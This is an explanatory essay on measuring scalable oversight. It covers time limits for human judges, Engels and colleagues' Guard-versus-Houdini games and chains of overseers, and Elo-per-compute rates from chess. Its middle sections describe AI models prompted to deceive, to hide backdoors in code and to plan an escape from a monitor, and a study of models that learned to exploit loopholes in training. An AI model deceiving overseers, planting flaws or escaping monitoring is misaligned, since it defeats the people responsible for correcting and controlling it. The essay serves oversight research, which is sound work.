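Heitz recommends first timing people without a limit, then choosing deadlines that extend slightly beyond the range of times they took. Deadlines that are too short make people guess, and very long ones have little effect. He says three deadlines are enough to fit the curve and that five to eight are common. But the formula has three unknowns (λ, β and δ), so three points can't also test whether it is right. Six or seven limits would reveal a second rise or a dip.

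Judges may not use all the time they're given, even if the limit is well chosen. Psychologists solve this with a response signal. Participants must wait for a tone before answering, and then typically have at most 300 milliseconds to respond. In an oversight experiment, the story could vanish after either 30 seconds or four minutes, and the judge could answer only then. If she doesn't know in advance which it will be, she can't approach short trials differently from long ones.

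If the time limit is unannounced, a judge reading a long text may have 30 seconds or 30 minutes, and can't sensibly decide whether to search for a keyword or begin at page one. People who supervise AI systems will usually know roughly how long they have and plan around it. Heitz describes a comparison in which the same people did the same quick task with announced deadlines and with response signals. The two curves were surprisingly similar, with slightly lower accuracy under signals. This is reassuring for quick decisions, but those involve little planning. For stories, the best compromise is probably to announce the limit and make judges wait until it expires before answering.

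Pay can move judges along the curve even when the time limit stays the same. In an experiment by the psychologist Fitts, participants gained a point for a fast correct answer and lost one for a slow wrong answer. When he wanted speed, they lost half a point for a slow correct answer and only a tenth for a fast wrong one. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped these two penalties. Participants were faster and less accurate under the first scheme than under the second. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of time alone should pay the same for a correct answer at every time limit.

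Heitz reports that people also become slower and more accurate when the gaps between questions are longer, since hurrying then gains them fewer extra questions, although some need about 20 trials to adjust and others don't adjust at all.

The effect of practice is harder to remove. Judges should first do a set of practice questions that don't count, and every time limit should then appear both early and late in the session. Another method is to adjust the deadline instead of fixing it. In an experiment that Heitz describes, Rinkenauer and colleagues lengthened or shortened deadlines until people reached target accuracies of 66%, 82% and 97.5%. This measures how long a judge needs to reach a given accuracy. However, the deadlines take many trials to settle, and the effect of practice can stay hidden because judges who improve end up with shorter deadlines.

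### When hurried judges change strategy

The equation describes a judge who always works the same way and sometimes has to stop early. Real judges may switch methods when time is short. Under one theory, the fast guess model, hurried people guess on some questions and work through the others completely. Their average accuracy then rises in a straight line with average time, much as an AI judge's did when Zhang and colleagues let it reason about a random share of questions.

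Swensson, a psychologist, tested this by asking people which of two rectangles was longer. Their answers fitted a mixture of guesses and careful decisions when the comparison was easy, but when it was hard, accuracy still rose with time after he excluded the likely guesses. Reed reached a similar result with response signals, which stop people from guessing early. So people do make partial progress, at least in simple tasks, but they also guess when the procedure allows it.

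These two kinds of failure can produce the same score but have different consequences for oversight. A judge who fully checks half of the answers and guesses on the rest gets 75% right if her checks never fail, and she knows which answers need another look. A judge who half-understands every question may also get 75% right, but she can't say where the errors are. Asking judges how confident they are after each answer would help distinguish the two.

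Time pressure can also improve how people work. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* cites an experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith in which people choosing software to buy searched for information best when they were under time pressure and also had to write down the reasons for their choice. It also describes an experiment on short maintenance tasks in which time pressure improved the performance of participants with both low and high knowledge. The curve from Wickelgren's equation can never fall, so fitting it to such data would hide the drop in accuracy that comes with extra time. The experimenter should look at the raw score for every time limit before fitting a curve.

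### Times that judges choose themselves

It is much cheaper to let people answer whenever they like, record how long they take, and draw the curve afterwards. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *RAIL*, a test of how well AI models understand audio. For the human comparison, 24 participants answered 640 questions, with two to five people on each. The researchers subtracted the length of the recording from each response time and left out responses over 60 seconds. For every whole number of seconds b from 0 to 60, they then calculated the share of answers that were both correct and given within b seconds.

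This curve shows the share of people who have answered correctly by each point in time, which differs from accuracy under a time limit. It can only rise, because a correct answer that counts at 10 seconds still counts at 11. It also treats everyone who hasn't yet answered as wrong. Under a real 10-second limit, those people would have given some answer, and some of those answers would have been right.

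Suppose a judge answers 100 two-option questions. Sixty are easy, and she gets 57 of them right after 10 seconds each. Forty are hard, and she gets 24 of them right after 40 seconds each. Her overall accuracy is 81%. Jin and colleagues' method would give her a score of 57% for a budget of 20 seconds, because she took longer than that on every hard question. With an actual limit of 20 seconds, she would still get the 57 easy ones right and could guess on the hard ones, which would bring her accuracy to about 77%. The limit would lower her accuracy by about 4 points, whereas the curve implies a drop of 24.

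Sorting the same answers by response time gives yet another result. Her quick answers are 95% correct and her slow ones 60%, because the slow questions were harder. In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists likewise spent longer on images with significant findings and on those they were less sure about. With each additional minute, the chance of correctly spotting a cancer was higher by a factor of 1.12 and, among very confident radiologists, the risk of a false alarm was higher by a factor of 1.42. These figures don't show what would have happened if the same radiologist had spent another minute on the same image.

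Self-chosen times can mislead even apart from differences in difficulty. Heitz simulated an experiment with deadlines of 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds and average accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%. Within each deadline, he could make slower answers more accurate, less accurate or equally accurate by changing how fast errors tended to be relative to correct answers. The rise in accuracy across deadlines stayed the same. He also shows two real experiments in which the curves within and across deadlines agreed, so self-chosen times can give the right answer, but checking this requires running the experiment with assigned limits.

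When people have no deadline, they tend to answer once they feel confident, as *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out. Their answers therefore contain little information about how accurate they would have been if stopped earlier. The curve is supposed to show this earlier accuracy, and no analysis can recover it from those answers.

Jin and colleagues used the audio curve to measure efficiency, meaning how quickly people and models reach correct answers, and for that purpose it makes sense to give slow answers less credit. Their version for AI models uses the length of the reasoning each model chose to write, up to 50 tokens. It has the same limitation, because a model that wrote 40 tokens might still have answered correctly if the experimenter had cut it off at 10.

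### How many judgments are needed

Accuracy at each limit is a proportion, and proportions are noisy. To compare two limits with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of judgments needed at each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 70% against 75%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 independent judgments per time limit.

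The number of judgments needed depends heavily on the size of the difference in accuracy. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290 judgments per time limit, but telling 70% from 72% takes about 8,100. If each doubling of time adds only 2 points, as a rough calculation from the AI judges suggested, most budgets won't cover enough judgments to compare neighbouring limits. Comparing 30 seconds with 16 minutes is far easier, because those five doublings would add 10 points. Fitting one curve to all the limits also helps if its formula is roughly right, because every judgment then contributes to the estimate.

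The main study by Parrish and colleagues was about the right size for a small version of this experiment. They released 2,944 arguments, two for each question, and three judges answered every question in each condition, which makes about 4,400 judgments per condition. All of these judgments had a 90-second limit. Splitting them evenly across three time limits would have given about 1,470 judgments per limit in each condition.

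But judgments by the same person are not fully independent, since a good judge tends to be right on many questions. If each judge answers 50 questions, all at one time limit, and the correlation between two answers by the same judge is 0.05, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each limit then needs about 4,300 judgments instead of 1,250, which takes 86 people.

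Fewer judges are needed if each one is tested at every time limit, with different questions at each, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. The questions should rotate too, so that each one appears at every limit but no judge sees it twice. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with subtle cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people, at four viewing times. If every observer saw every image at each time, there were 480 readings per viewing time, but from only four people. Such a design can compare viewing times quite well for those four, but it provides little evidence about other radiologists.

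Long time limits account for most of the cost. The experiment collects 1,250 judgments at each of six limits (30 seconds and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes), which takes about 656 hours if judges wait until the time is up. At the $16.40 an hour that Parrish and colleagues estimated for their judges, the judging costs roughly $10,800, about half of it for the 16-minute limit.

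## How are curves of oversight success against Elo gaps built?

Researchers build curves of oversight success against Elo gaps from games between AI models, so they pay for computing instead of judges' hours. Engels and colleagues built theirs to estimate the risk that oversight fails. They point out that most proposals for supervising strong AI systems with weaker ones include no failure rate. In contrast, US rules require civilian aircraft to stay below one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and nuclear reactors below one case of core damage per 10,000 years.

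The method rates how good each model is at overseeing and at evading oversight, and relates both ratings to the model's general ability. It then uses these relationships to calculate how often an overseer would succeed against a model that is more able by a given amount.

### Every Guard plays every Houdini

Engels and colleagues call the overseeing player the Guard and the overseen player Houdini. Houdini tries to get something past the Guard, such as a false answer or a flaw in a program, and each game ends with a win for one of them. Results can vary between games with the same two models, so the researchers repeat each pairing and record the share of games that the Guard wins. Every model plays as Guard against every model as Houdini, so 14 models give 14 × 14 = 196 win rates for each type of game.

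Each model then gets two ratings per game, called domain Elos, because a model may be good at spotting deception but poor at deceiving. E_G rates its play as Guard, and E_H rates its play as Houdini. The Elo formula turns Houdini's lead over the Guard, E_H − E_G, into the Guard's chance of winning.

An Elo rating is the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026). If the Guard's strength is γ_G and Houdini's is γ_H, the Guard wins a share γ_G/(γ_G + γ_H) of their games. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength.

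Each role's single rating has to fit many results. Suppose Guard A beats Houdini X in 50% of games and Houdini Y in 76%, while Guard B beats X in only 24%. A and X then have equal ratings, and Y and B are both 200 points lower. Because B and Y are also equal, the formula predicts that B wins half of their games. If B actually wins 40%, no set of ratings matches all four results, and even the best fit is slightly off for some of them.

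Engels and colleagues choose the ratings that maximise the sum, over all pairings, of

w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p),

where w is the Guard's observed win rate and p is the predicted one. For a single pairing, this expression is largest when p equals w. The researchers also refit the ratings on 200 random resamples of the results to see how uncertain each one is.

Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating in a game would change nothing. A rating of 1200 in one game therefore can't be compared with 1200 in another.

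### Relating skill in a game to general ability

The curve's horizontal axis shows general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site calculates the ratings from the votes. The 14 models, which played the games between February and April 2025, had general Elos from 1103, for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B, to 1377, for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This 274-point range is moderate, since the Elo formula implies that visitors would still prefer the lowest-rated model's answer to the highest-rated one's about 17% of the time.

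Engels and colleagues expect domain Elo to stay flat at first, then rise in a straight line, then level off. A toddler who can't make legal chess moves doesn't win more games by becoming slightly cleverer. At the other extreme, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and further intelligence is of no use to either. The formula for a model with general Elo g is

E(g) = E₁ + α[ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)],

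where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two ReLU terms give the "double ReLU" model its name. E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, g₁ is the general Elo at which the rise begins, and g₂ is the general Elo at which it ends. The slope α is the number of domain points that a model gains for each general point in between.

In an invented game where E₁ is 900, α is 2, g₁ is 1150 and g₂ is 1300, a model with a general Elo of 1100 or 1150 has a domain Elo of 900. The domain Elo is 1000 at a general Elo of 1200, and 1100 at 1250. From 1300 onwards it stays at 1200, because the second ReLU term then grows as fast as the first and cancels any further gain. The shape resembles Wickelgren's curve of accuracy against time, which also has a flat start and a ceiling, although its rise is curved rather than straight.

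This shape was tested on a counting game. Players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The starting player can always win by saying only 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. The language models wrote programs that played the game against each other. All three parts of the curve appeared. The weakest models often broke the rules, stronger ones did steadily better, and the strongest wrote programs that played perfectly. On the upper plateau, the starting player's ratings were higher than the second player's, as expected when the starting player can always win.

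Other games may show only part of the curve, because the tested models may all lie on the rising part. The researchers therefore fitted four versions to the data: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full double ReLU. They chose between them with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2(k − ln L),

where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit of that version. The version with the lowest AIC wins. A straight line has two parameters, each plateau adds one, and an added parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to pay for itself. If a line reaches ln L = −50, its AIC is 104. Adding a plateau that raises ln L to −49.4 gives an AIC of 104.8, so the plain line is preferable. If the plateau raises ln L to −48 instead, the AIC falls to 102 and the plateau stays.

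Fourteen models is a small sample for the AIC. With the standard small-sample correction, the first plateau would have to raise ln L by about 1.65 instead of 1, so the uncorrected criterion may sometimes accept a plateau that the data barely support.

### What an Arena rating measures

Arena ratings measure how much visitors like a model's answers, which is not quite the same as how able the model is. In the counting game, a few models with low general ratings did not fit the expected curve when they played first. Engels and colleagues suspect that the ratings caused the mismatch, since some models may do well in the Arena because their answers suit people's preferences rather than because they are more intelligent. They consider Arena Elo a reasonably reliable but imperfect proxy for general intelligence.

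*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the Arena for treating companies unequally. Some, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could test many versions of a model in private without publishing them all. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each measured rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high. The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the company offers to the public, so combining the leaderboard's rating with game results from the public version may mix data from two different versions.

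The critique also reports that 61.4% of the Arena's data went to companies with proprietary models, and estimates that training on such data can improve a model's rank considerably. The four highest-rated of the 14 models in the oversight games came from OpenAI and Google. If these advantages inflated their general ratings, the upper end of the horizontal axis is stretched and the fitted lines are too flat. The Guard and Houdini lines share that axis, so both would be flattened in roughly the same proportion. A finding that Guards improve faster than Houdinis should therefore still hold, but the success rate at a gap of 400 points would change.

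Slopes depend on the distances between models as well as their order, and the distances can be wrong even when the order is right. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compares Elo ratings based on AI judges' verdicts with ratings based on human votes. The AI judges often put the models in the right order, but their ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge. These figures don't apply directly to the Arena, which uses human votes, but an error of that size would be 10% to 23% of the range covered by the 14 models.

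### The four games

In Mafia, a party game of hidden roles, five villagers (the Guards) try to find the one Mafia player (Houdini). Each night Houdini removes a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote Houdini out, and Houdini wins when only one villager is left. The Guard and Houdini ratings both rose roughly in line with general Elo, but the Guard rating rose faster, so more capable models improved more at detecting deception than at deceiving. Engels and colleagues tested only this line-up and caution that adding Mafia players or other roles could change the slopes.

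In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard reads the transcript and picks a side. The Guard can't see the text that contains the answer. The researchers drew 20 questions from each of four collections, including the long stories that Pang and colleagues used, and based their main curves on TruthfulQA, whose questions often invite a mistaken answer. Guards with a higher general Elo judged better, but a higher general Elo hardly changed Houdini's rating. One likely reason is that the same model plays both Houdinis, so a stronger model improves the honest side as well as the dishonest one.

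Backdoor Code tests code review. Houdini alters a working program to give a wrong result in a rare case while still passing the ordinary tests, and the Guard decides whether the code is sound. The Guard gives five verdicts, and the majority counts. Houdinis generally had lower ratings than Guards because such a change is hard to make. But Houdini's rating rose steeply with general Elo, while the Guard's was nearly flat. If both trends continued, sufficiently able models would become better at hiding flaws than at finding them.

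Wargames takes place at a fictional AI company. One model, Houdini, plays an AI system that wants to escape, and another, the Guard, plays the system that monitors it. Both write plans for each of five months, and a third model, the Narrator, decides what happens. Models' ratings in both roles rose with their general Elo, and the Guard ratings rose faster. The researchers changed the rules several times to make the game harder for Houdini, with little effect on the results. They left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often refused to play. The ratings depend on how effective a plan appears to the Narrator, and a plan it judges effective might fail at a real company.

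Engels and colleagues conclude that in a good oversight game, Guards have a higher starting point and a steeper slope than Houdinis. When the slopes differ, lowering the Guard's general Elo by 100 points has a different effect from raising Houdini's by 100. This matters for experiments that weaken a judge with a time limit.

In all four games, the researchers prompted the Houdinis to deceive. They would have preferred to train the models to be adversarial, but could not do so with the many closed models. They warn that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

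*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studied eight models that had learned in training to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks instead of solving the problems. Monitor models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read their written reasoning to find the cheating. Larger monitors did better, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little for such a large increase. Cheating was harder to detect in stronger models because they wrote better reasoning. The results resemble Mafia and Wargames more than Debate, since greater ability helped both the monitors and the models they monitored. The small gain from the largest monitor might be the start of a plateau, but three monitor sizes are too few to tell.

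### Chains of overseers

Nested scalable oversight is based on the idea that a Guard that would lose to a much stronger Houdini might still beat a slightly stronger one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines to calculate how often such a chain would succeed and how many steps it should have.

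They start with a Guard and a target Houdini whose general Elos differ by Δ_general. They divide this gap into n equal steps, so that each Guard oversees a model Δ_general/n points above it. Δ_domain is the target Houdini's lead over the starting Guard in domain Elo. On the rising parts of the lines, a Guard gains m_G domain points per general point, and a Houdini gains m_H. In step j, Houdini's domain lead over the Guard is then

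D_j = Δ_domain − m_H Δ_general (1 − j/n) − m_G Δ_general (j − 1)/n.

The term with m_H lowers Houdini's rating because the Houdini in step j is weaker than the final target. The term with m_G raises the Guard's rating because this Guard is more able than the one that started the chain. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the rates for the steps:

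P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where p_j = 1 / (1 + 10^(D_j/400)).

If both slopes are 1, Houdini's lead in every step is Δ_domain − Δ_general + Δ_general/n. If the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0, the target is far more able than the starting Guard in general but no better at this game. With one step, Houdini's lead is 0 and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With two steps, each Houdini is 200 domain points behind its Guard. Each step succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). With three steps, each Houdini is about 267 points behind and each step succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed 56% of the time.

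The table adds longer chains and a harder game, in which the domain gap is also 400.

| Steps | Each step, domain gap 0 | Whole chain, domain gap 0 | Each step, domain gap 400 | Whole chain, domain gap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% | 44% | 0.03% |

Adding a step makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. In the easier game, a Guard leads a Houdini of equal general ability by 400 domain points, so it would win 91% of games. Shorter steps bring the Guard's win rate in each match closer to 91%. In the harder game, players of equal general ability have equal domain points, so even the shortest step succeeds at most half the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the two gaps are equal and both slopes are 1. In their calculations,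 one step is also best whenever Houdini has the advantage at equal general ability.

When the Guard has a very large advantage, there is a simple rule for the best number of steps. The chance of failure in each step is then tiny, and the chance that the chain fails is roughly n times as large. With both slopes at 1, this total is proportional to n × 10^(Δ_general/(400n)). It is smallest at

n = Δ_general × ln(10)/400,

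which gives 8.6 steps for a general gap of 1,500 points, or nine in practice. For a gap of 400 it gives 2.3, close to the two steps that were best in the example above.

Within one game, a more able target usually has a higher domain Elo too, and success generally falls as the general gap grows. If the domain gap instead stays at 0 while the general gap doubles from 400 to 800, the model's best success rate rises from 58% to 88%, with five steps. This doesn't mean that more able targets are easier to oversee. If a target 800 points more able is still only level with the Guard at the game, the game must favour Guards even more strongly than it did at a gap of 400.

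Engels and colleagues measured single games and multiplied the predicted success rates to estimate how a chain of overseers would perform, without running one. They acknowledge that steps in a real chain may depend on one another. If two steps each succeed 76% of the time and fail independently, both succeed 58% of the time. That rises to 76% if the same weakness defeats both overseers on the same occasions, and falls to 52% if their failures never coincide.

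The calculation also treats a model as trustworthy once its Guard has won. Finding one flaw in one program doesn't make the model that wrote it a reliable overseer of the next model. Someone would have to correct the model and check that the correction worked, and the games include neither step.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if the process has to run many times. Engels and colleagues describe a case in which any failure means a permanent loss of control. The chance of keeping control then shrinks by the same factor with every run, so a process that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 runs without a failure. To fail only once in 10,000 games, a Guard would have to be about 1,600 domain points ahead of Houdini.

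### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

For a target 400 general Elo points above the starting Guard, Engels and colleagues calculated success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Each figure uses the number of steps that works best in that game. The calculation assumes that the ratings keep following the fitted lines without reaching a plateau, even though the 400-point gap is wider than the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models tested.

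The rates are low in Mafia and Wargames even though the Guards' lines are steeper there. The starting Guard stays the same while the target gets stronger, so with a single step, a wider gap raises only Houdini's rating. A steeper Guard line helps only when there are intermediate overseers, and each of these adds another chance to fail. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, Houdini's steeper line puts it ahead of Guards of equal general ability, and one step is best again.

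*Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies deception in negotiations between language models, correctly summarises these results as success rates below 52%, but that figure comes from Debate alone, where guessing gives 50%. By the correction for guessing used earlier for reading studies, 51.7% is only 3.4% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Debate therefore looks far safer than the other games largely because its judges have only two options. Engels and colleagues make the same point about guessing and use it to explain why the Debate curve levels off near 50%. Houdini's nearly flat line would also keep the curve level, because a debater with a higher general Elo would be hardly any harder to judge.

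Engels and colleagues add that random players almost never win the other games, but this seems doubtful for Mafia. The villagers get two votes before they lose. If they voted at random and chance settled any ties, they would remove Houdini in 37.5% of games that open with a vote, or in 46.7% of games that open with a night, both far above 13.5%. Houdini can mislead villagers into doing worse than random voters, but the Elo formula would also predict a rate close to zero for very weak villagers who guessed. Backdoor Code has a similar problem. A Guard that flipped a coin would flag about half of the flawed programs, although it would also reject half of the sound ones.

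## Can minutes of judging be converted into Elo points?

Converting minutes into Elo points would let researchers combine the two kinds of curve. If a two-minute limit weakened judges by 175 Elo points, for example, researchers could plot that result on the same axis as the games between AI models. This works only if a strong judge with little time behaves like a weaker judge with more time on every kind of question.

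In symbols, a judge's chance of being right on question i must have the form

Pᵢ = Fᵢ(a + g(t)),

where a is the judge's rating, t is the time allowed and g(t) is the number of rating points that this much time adds. Fᵢ is a rising curve whose position depends on how hard the question is. The function g has to be the same for every judge and every question. Cutting the limit from four minutes to two then costs everyone g(4) − g(2) points, and that is the exchange rate.

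Under Wickelgren's equation, judges who differ only in how fast they work can meet this condition, but judges with different ceilings can't.

### Finding the matching judge

An experimenter can convert a time limit into Elo points by finding a weaker judge who is as accurate without the limit as a stronger judge is with it. Suppose four judges, rated 1100, 1200, 1300 and 1400, answer two-option questions without a time limit and get 60%, 68%, 76% and 84% right. Dana, the judge rated 1400, then answers similar questions under four time limits.

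| Dana's limit | Dana's accuracy | Rating of an untimed judge with the same accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 64% | 1150 | 250 |
| 2 minutes | 70% | 1225 | 175 |
| 4 minutes | 76% | 1300 | 100 |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 1350 | 50 |

Only the four-minute result matches one of the other judges exactly. The Elo values for the other times are linear interpolations between the judges' scores. Going from one minute to two adds 75 points, as does going from two to four, but going from four to eight adds only 50.

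The ratings are less precise than they look. Eight percentage points of accuracy correspond to 100 rating points here, so an error of five percentage points shifts the rating by about 62 points. The method stops working near chance level, because very different judges all score about 50% and Dana's score could match any of them.

The common-scale condition can also fail when two judges' totals are equal. Suppose half of the questions depend on evidence scattered through a story and half on a difficult inference from one short passage. Eli, the untimed judge with a rating of 1300, gets 88% of the scattered-evidence questions right and 64% of the inference questions. Dana, with four minutes, gets 68% and 84%. Both average 76%, but the four-minute limit is equivalent to 100 points only for this mixture of questions. If the next set is 80% scattered evidence, Eli scores 83% and Dana 71%. If it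 is 80% inference, Eli scores 69% and Dana 81%.

An experimenter can check for this by matching the judges separately on each kind of question. Setting time limits for more than one judge also helps. If every doubling of time is worth the same number of points, and Dana with two minutes matches Eli with four, then Dana with four should match Eli with eight.

Researchers could also rate Dana directly, as a separate Guard at each time limit, against the same Houdinis. If she beats one Houdini in 64% of games with one minute and 76% with four minutes, her two ratings differ by 100 domain points under the Elo formula. The table gives 150 because it uses general ratings, and in this example a Guard gains two domain points for every three general points over that range. Guessing distorts these ratings too, since a judge who guesses between two options still wins half the games.

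### The exchange rate in chess

Chess already has ratings and clocks, and chess programs can play thousands of games at any speed. Testers can give a program one second per move, then two, and rate it as a separate player at each speed.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Elo points into speed using a rate from the testers of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Under this rate, a lead of ΔE Elo points is equivalent to running exp(ΔE/142.987) times as fast. Doubling a program's speed has the same effect as doubling its thinking time, so each doubling adds 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points.

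Comparing programs from different decades gives a lower figure. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates each tenfold increase in computing power with 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Newer programs also had better software, which may account for some of that gain. The team behind Deep Blue, the computer built to beat world champion Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

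Even a single program doesn't gain Elo points at a fixed rate as it searches more. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is rated 1,658 when it plays without looking ahead and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 of those points. A much smaller model, trained to copy the full one, gained 176 points from the same increase.

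| What increased | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's speed | 99 |
| Computing power of chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 |
| Deep Blue's speed, as its designers expected | 60 |
| Searches by the 2026 program, from 10,000 to 100,000 | 41 |
| Searches by its smaller copy, over the same range | 53 |

These differences become very large over a wide gap. At 99 points per doubling, a program 400 points behind needs about 16 times as much thinking time to catch up. At 41 points per doubling, it needs about 830 times as much, or more if returns keep shrinking. Lost ability can also be hard to make up for with more searches. With 100,000 searches, the smaller copy reached 2,873, still 241 points below the full model with a tenth as many searches.

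*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares such rates with a theoretical one of exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in computing, or about 120 per doubling. The theoretical rate holds in a game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two times out of three, and the Elo formula gives the same odds for a lead of about 120 points.

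A judge won't necessarily improve at this rate. In the number game, the best draw wins automatically, but a judge who thinks of ten possible verdicts still has to recognise the right one. Choosing the most common verdict wouldn't correct a misunderstanding that affects all ten.

### Trading training for search

The board game Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board, comes closest to meeting the common-scale condition. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each program learned by playing against itself and searched ahead through possible moves during a game. The amount of training can therefore represent a judge's ability, and the amount of search can represent the time a judge spends.

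On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. A tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points on the rising part of the curve. Fifteen times as much search was therefore also worth roughly 500 points, or 128 per doubling. Within this range, these two rates are enough to convert search into training, and both into Elo.

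The trade has limits at both ends. A program must examine at least one position, so a well-trained program that searches only one can't give up any more search. At the other end, each program's rating followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew from 1 to 512 positions, so more search eventually added little. Human judges may reach both limits sooner, because nobody can read a long proof in ten seconds and many people would still misunderstand it after ten hours.

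Jones also points out that Elo ratings assume a consistent order among players. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order, so the ratings can't predict who will win. A similar problem could arise with judges if a hurried expert catches models that bluff but misses errors deep in a long calculation, while a patient beginner does the opposite. Which judge did better would then depend on the model, and no single rating could describe either judge.

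### Human players at two speeds

Chess players' results in very fast games track their ratings surprisingly closely. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz tournaments, in which each game lasts about five minutes and players have less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in the players' ratings. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) puts the lowest figure among his samples at 64%.

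These figures correspond to correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, but a high correlation doesn't show that less time lowers every player's rating by the same number of points. Slow and fast ratings would correlate perfectly if blitz lowered every rating by 300 points, but also if it halved every player's distance from the average, in which case strong players would lose many more points than weak ones.

Differences in skill appear to shrink when players have less time. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time controls became tighter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches.

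For example, a player rated 2400 should score 76% against one rated 2200. If that falls to 70% in blitz, the gap between them has shrunk from 200 points to 147. The stronger player may have lost 53 more points than the weaker one from the same cut in time. Alternatively, blunders may make fast games more random, or some people may be better at blitz than their slow ratings suggest. In each case, subtracting the same number of points from both players would give the wrong prediction.

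It is less clear how the effect of hurrying changes with skill. Burns found that time pressure reduced the differences between players, but less so among the stronger ones. Van Harreveld and his colleagues concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much for strong players as for weak ones. In a small experiment that Vidulich and Tsang review, three weaker players chose worse moves in blitz, while three masters seemed unaffected. However, the two groups did not differ on that experiment's measure of move quality even in slow games, when the masters should have won almost every time.

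Top players play worse when they have less time. Vidulich and Tsang compared 20 grandmasters in slow games, with an average of three minutes per move, and in blitz games, with 7.5 seconds, or 1/24 of the time. In blitz, the grandmasters made more frequent and bigger mistakes. Their average loss from imperfect moves rose from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns per move, and 18 of the 20 did worse.

Hurried experts may also make different mistakes from those of weaker players. Vidulich and Tsang describe Chang and Lane's study of blitz games, in which strong players blundered less often and tended to blunder in positions that needed deeper calculation. In the invented example, Dana's errors are likewise concentrated where time matters most. But the strong and weak players in Chang and Lane's study were all in a hurry. A direct test would compare hurried masters with unhurried club players who score equally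 well.

In these studies both players have less time, but in oversight only the judge does. Kasparov's simultaneous exhibitions are closer to oversight, because he had to divide his attention between several opponents. His performance fell from a rating of 2750 to 2646. The psychologists Gobet and Simon considered this a small loss, but van Harreveld and colleagues note that it would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth. The loss was measured for one exceptional player, so we can't assume that another player would have lost the same 104 points.

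### When the ranking depends on the budget

Language models offer a direct test of whether extra time helps everyone equally. If each increase in the time budget added the same number of Elo points to every model, all of them would improve but their order would never change.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models at seven token limits, doubling from 64 up to 4,096. The models came from three families and had 8 to 70 billion parameters. They answered 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. On all three benchmarks, the best model changed with the token limit.

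| Token budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 70B, 62.4% | Llama 70B, 21.3% | Llama 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama 70B, 49.4% | Llama 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Llama 70B, 63.3% | Llama 70B, 40.9% |
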